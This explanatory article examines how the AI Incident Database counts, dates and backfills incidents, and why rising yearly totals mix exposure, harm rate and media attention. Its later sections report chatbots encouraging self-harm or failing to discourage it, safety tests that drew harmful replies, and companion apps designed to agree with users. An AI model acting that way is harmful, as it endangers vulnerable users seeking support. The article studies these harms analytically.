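The AI Incident Database files later news articles, lawsuits, recalls and regulators' findings about an event under that event's existing incident number. For example, incident 1633, about security breaches involving OpenAI and Anthropic agents, includes a Reuters story and an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Without such a rule, totals can grow quickly. The OECD's monitor groups articles automatically within a four-day window, so it may count a follow-up story a month later as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

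Repeated events are harder to count. An editor can file a close repeat of a known incident as a variant instead of creating a new incident. If that would hide important differences, such as who was involved or where it happened, the editor can still give it a separate number. When nobody knows which system was used, Atherton and McGregor usually prefer to link the two events as related incidents. This will often apply to deepfake scams, because victims seldom know which tool made the video.

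The database can count a campaign as one incident, count its parts as separate incidents, or do both. Suppose a criminal group runs 40 adverts in three countries over two months, starting on 1 March. In the adverts, a deepfaked finance minister promotes a fake investment. On 20 March a pensioner in one country loses €30,000. On 5 April a bank clerk in another stops a customer from sending money.

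- If the only source is a police statement about the whole operation, the editors would normally create **one** incident. Neither the 40 adverts nor a later trial would add to the count.
- If local newspapers also describe the pensioner's loss and the blocked transfer, the editors may create an incident for each and keep the one for the campaign, making **three**.
- If the local stories appear but nobody realises that the same group was behind both, there would be **two**.

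All three results follow the rules, although the criminals did the same things each time. However, Atherton and McGregor say that editors should not create records merely to have one for every post or target, and that each smaller event must be independently documented.

Real records vary just as much in scope. A scam network that reportedly used 15,500 web domains counts as one incident (Incident 1486). Apparently AI-generated videos of Kosovar voters at airports count as two (Incidents 1515 and 1516), one for the batch supporting the politician Albin Kurti and one for the batch opposing him.

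### Which date a record gets

Editors date an incident by when the harmful event happened or, for a continuing harm, when it first occurred. For a campaign, they use the earliest identifiable event, which would be 1 March in the invented example. The incidents for the pensioner and the blocked transfer would have their own dates. If the editors can't establish when an event happened, they use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation. If there is none, they use the date of the first public report of harm or, as a last resort, the publication date of the source they started from.

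A fallback date can move an event into the wrong year. Incident 1419 concerns deepfake images of the broadcaster Gráinne Seoige that reportedly circulated during Ireland's 2024 general election campaign. The database dates it 16 February 2025, months after the vote, so anyone who counts incidents by year will put it in 2025.

### Two batches of new records

Atherton's roundups show how much the archive's growth depends on what the editors choose to research. The editors added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, an increase of 36%. These figures go by the date each incident was added to the database, and many of the events were much older. Of the first 109, 64 were dated before February 2026, including 47 from before 2026. The oldest, about a betting company targeting a recovering gambler, was dated July 2017.

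Adding older events in this way is called backfilling. It makes the archive more complete, and it may be the only way to include incidents from places with little English-language coverage. Totals for past years can therefore keep rising long after those years end.

The later batch includes at least 15 incidents from Kosovo, a tenth of the total, although Kosovo has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated media around the country's election prompted a closer look at local coverage, and that he then collected earlier cases that had received little or no attention abroad. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country.

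That one search reversed an apparent trend. Atherton's group for political manipulation grew from 16 incidents in the earlier batch to 25 in the later one, but 14 of the 25 came from Kosovo. Without those, the group would have shrunk to 11.

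## What the rising yearly count shows and does not show

The AI Incident Database is best known for its yearly incident count, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) charts in the responsible AI chapter of its annual AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, a 55% increase.

### The AI Index figures

The chapter has been titled *Responsible AI* for three years. The 2024 edition (Reuel, 2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023, and the 2025 edition (Reuel, 2025) reported 233 for 2024. In the table, the last column for these two editions is calculated backwards from the published growth rate.

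| AI Index edition | Latest year covered | Incidents in that year | Growth | Incidents in the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 123 | 32.3% | about 93 |
| 2025 | 2024 | 233 | 56.4% | about 149 |
| 2026 | 2025 | 362 | 55.4% | 233 |

The 2023 edition does not belong in this series because it took its incidents from AIAAIC (The Decoder, *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing*, 2023). AIAAIC defines an incident differently.

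Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the total for 2023 rose from 123 to about 149 because the editors had added more events from that year. If Reuel had compared 2024 with the original 123, the growth rate would have been 89% instead of 56.4%.

This revision also shows that the chart counts incidents by the year they happened, not the year the editors added them. A count by date of entry would barely change once a year was over, and it would have no incidents for 2012, the first year on the chart, because the database did not yet exist. Because the editors add some incidents after the year they happened, the latest year is always incomplete when Stanford publishes it, and the total for 2025 will probably grow.

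The 2025 and 2026 editions both give 233 incidents for 2024. Since the 2023 total changed so much in a year, Stanford HAI may have reused the old figure for 2024 instead of updating it. If so, the last two growth rates are not comparable. The 56.4% compares a new total with one that had a year of later additions, while the 55.4% compares two totals as first published. Based on first-published totals alone, growth slowed from 89% to 55%.

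### From caveat to headline

Stanford's caveats about the count are sensible. In 2024, Reuel attributed the rise to wider use of AI and greater awareness of its misuse, and added that better tracking could mean earlier incidents were underreported. A year later, Reuel said the real number was probably higher, because the database relies on public media reports. In 2026, Stanford HAI warned that coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible events. It still prefers the AIID as its main source, citing the database's "reliability and stable incident records", although it explains in the next footnote that totals for past years keep changing. The individual records may well be stable, but the changing totals make a chart of yearly counts less reliable.

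Coverage of the yearly count rarely includes its caveats. Stanford HAI's own news summary, *AI Index 2025* (2025), lists the 233 incidents under the heading "A Jump in Problematic AI". The Tom's Hardware headline *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* (2025) omits that these were reported incidents. Wanyoike's *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024* (2025), in the Kenyan newspaper *The Star*, describes them as harms or near-harms "caused by AI", but the database's definition requires only an alleged harm in which an AI system is implicated.

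The people who run the database are not entirely consistent either. In their guide for researchers, Atherton and McGregor warn against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without "a defensible exposure denominator", meaning a figure for how much opportunity for harm there was. They add that a company may have many incidents because it has many products. Yet in June 2026 McGregor called the database the world's standard measure of AI harms. It is standard in that Stanford and the press use it, but the guide gives good reasons not to treat its totals as a measure of harm.

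*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote, treats as a warning a *Guardian* story that he lists among the database's achievements. An informal post on the database's blog had called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in its headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

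### Three factors in one total

Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both argue that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm gets recorded. As a formula:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × recording share**

Suppose, for example, that people used AI systems a billion times in 2024, that 2.33 in every million uses caused harm, and that one harmful event in ten reached the database. There would have been 2,330 harmful events and 233 recorded incidents. For the count to grow by a factor of 1.55, the changes in the three factors have to multiply to 1.55. Many combinations do, including these invented ones:

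| What changed | Exposure | Harm rate | Recording share | Recorded incidents | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI became more dangerous | ×1 | ×1.55 | ×1 | ×1.55 | ×1.55 |
| People used AI more | ×1.55 | ×1 | ×1 | ×1.55 | ×1.55 |
| Use doubled and AI became safer | ×2 | ×0.775 | ×1 | ×1.55 | ×1.55 |
| More of the harm was recorded | ×1 | ×1 | ×1.55 | ×1.55 | ×1 |
| Use quadrupled, AI became safer and less was recorded | ×4 | ×0.5 | ×0.775 | ×1.55 | ×2 |

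Critics of the rising count make two objections that are easy to confuse. The first is that a larger share of incidents is now recorded, because journalists and editors notice more of the harm. Richards and colleagues write more generally that incident data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. The second objection is that AI is now used more widely, which creates more opportunities for harm. Abraham and colleagues expect the public to mistake this wider use for growing danger unless analysts do a great deal of work to add information about deployment.

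If the attention objection is right, total harm may not have grown, but the deployment objection implies that it has. If the share of incidents that get recorded has not changed, a 55% rise in recorded incidents means a 55% rise in harm, even if each use of AI became safer. Safer use may reassure an engineer who wants to know whether the technology is improving, but a fraud investigator would still have 55% more victims.

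The formula treats each record as one real harmful event, which is a simplification because some allegations are false and some records cover thousands of victims.

### Does the OECD's monitor confirm the rise?

Stanford HAI supports its chart with a second source, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months, nearly as many as the AIID has for all of 2025. Stanford HAI concludes that both databases show "a consistent and sharp increase" in reported incidents.

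The monitor's rising total helps address one doubt, because software sorts its news stories and extra work by the AIID's editors can't explain the rise. It doesn't address the attention objection, because both databases depend on news, and Mengesha and colleagues think the databases' sources overlap substantially. If newspapers assigned twice as many reporters to AI, both totals would probably rise even if there were no more harm.

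The monitor's totals can also exaggerate growth. In Mengesha and colleagues' search for US self-harm cases, matches rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but the number of individual cases rose only from one to three.

The OECD has remarked that incidents fell as a share of AI news. The share is useful for checking the effect of overall press interest, since it would have stayed level if the press had simply covered every AI topic more. But it is a weak measure of safety, because it compares incidents with news coverage rather than with how much AI is used. A year full of product launches and stock-market stories would lower the share even if AI caused just as much harm.

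In the same chapter, Stanford HAI reports a survey of business leaders that it ran with the consultancy McKinsey. This is a better check because it does not depend on news coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So the share of organisations affected did not grow, but the affected ones seem to have had more incidents. The survey does not cover harms outside these organisations, such as a pensioner losing money to a deepfake scam, and managers may not know about or admit every incident.

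### Comparing incidents with use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper about insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI incidents relative to AI use, like road deaths per mile driven. McGregor is one of the paper's many authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Their incident index combines the AIID's generative-AI incidents with lawsuits and with figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts and harmful content. Their usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on AI models.

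From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The number of incidents in the AIID alone roughly doubled in that time, while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold.

Trout and colleagues see two opposite biases in the AIID's part of the index. Public attention inflates the count, but individual incidents may stop making the news as AI becomes routine. They suspect that this underreporting "heavily dominates". If they are right, their finding of improvement per use is weaker, because harm would have grown faster than the incident index. The share of incidents that their sources record would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level to cancel out the whole improvement. That is a very large drop for two years, so some improvement per use seems likely.

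The size of the improvement is far less certain. Most of the incidents happen to consumers, and business spending, such as a bank's on document processing, doesn't increase consumers' exposure to chatbots. The paper's closest match between incidents and use comes from a single company, OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, its content-moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and its daily messages 5.8-fold, so violations per message fell by only about 12%. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a company that invests more in detection finds more violations.

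### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues examined one type of harm in detail. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where US users sought support.

Mengesha and colleagues found two matching incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 incidents were suicides. Of the 2025 incidents, six concerned individuals, three were safety tests that drew harmful replies, and three described a wider pattern. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two records, including one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

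Since few such conversations ever become news, they also made an estimate from usage data:

1. **Exposure:** OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this rate to US users of all chatbots, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
2. **Harm:** From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.
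3. **Harm per exposure:** Harm grew by a factor of about 1.67 while exposure tripled. Dividing 1.67 by 3 gives 0.56, so a relevant conversation was a little over half as likely to go badly in 2025 as in 2024. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its result of 0.55 is about right.)

Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful. Their simulation, which allowed for rough errors in the estimates, gave a 58.6% probability that the trend was mitigating, 31.6% that it was unclassifiable and 9.8% that it was "escalating", meaning that harm per exposure was rising without any fall in exposure.

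The main weakness is that the estimate uses OpenAI's figures for every chatbot. ChatGPT's share of use was falling, and companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, are designed to agree with their users. The estimate assumes a constant harm rate through July 2025, so all of the estimated improvement comes from the last five months of the year, after OpenAI released a new model. OpenAI also measured bad responses on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones.

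If the estimates are roughly right, the raw count can greatly overstate the growth in harm. Matching incidents grew sixfold, but harm grew by a factor of only 1.67, because exposure tripled while the harm rate fell to 0.56 of its earlier level. The recording share, which is the number of records per harmful conversation, therefore rose by a factor of about 3.6. Counting only the incidents about individuals, it still rose by a factor of 1.8. These numbers of incidents are tiny, but they suggest that underreporting shrank, whereas Trout and colleagues suspect it is growing. The recording share probably rises for harms that are becoming a news story and falls for those that have stopped being one.

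### Correcting the count

Abraham and colleagues borrowed methods from public health, where officials often have to act on late and incomplete case numbers. They made three corrections to the AIID's data:

- **Reporting delay:** They estimated how long incidents take to be reported and used this to fill in recent months. If 60% of incidents normally appear within three months, for example, 30 incidents from a month that ended three months ago suggest a true total of 50. The average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days.
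- **Exposure:** They divided incidents by a measure of use. For self-driving cars they had the miles driven in California. For deepfakes they relied on how many GitHub users had starred eight popular software tools, which is a much weaker measure.
- **Media attention:** For deepfakes, they used Google search interest to remove the effect of publicity. This risks removing some real harm too, since a wave of scams can itself make people search for "deepfake".

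Self-driving cars are a rare case where the database can be checked against mandatory reports. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID recorded at most four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The AIID's monthly count was a poor guide to when collisions rose or fell. Its correlation with the state's count was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match, and allowing for reporting delays raised this only to 0.199. Some of the mismatch may arise because the AIID also includes Teslas with human drivers and incidents outside California.

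When Abraham and colleagues adjusted for mileage, incidents per mile appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat. But the fall was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. They concluded that even with such corrections, the AIID alone is not enough to determine risk. They recommended that expert panels use the data and their own knowledge of the technology to judge whether a type of harm is rare, expanding or established.

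None of these corrections accounts for severity. In a yearly total, a fatal crash counts the same as a wrongly suspended account. MIT's AI Incident Tracker grades the severity of harm in the AIID's records. Its grades can show whether the recorded harms are becoming more serious, but they exclude events the database missed and depend on how well the reports describe the harm. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents involving the most advanced AI are becoming more severe, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. This could be true even if the harm rate is falling.
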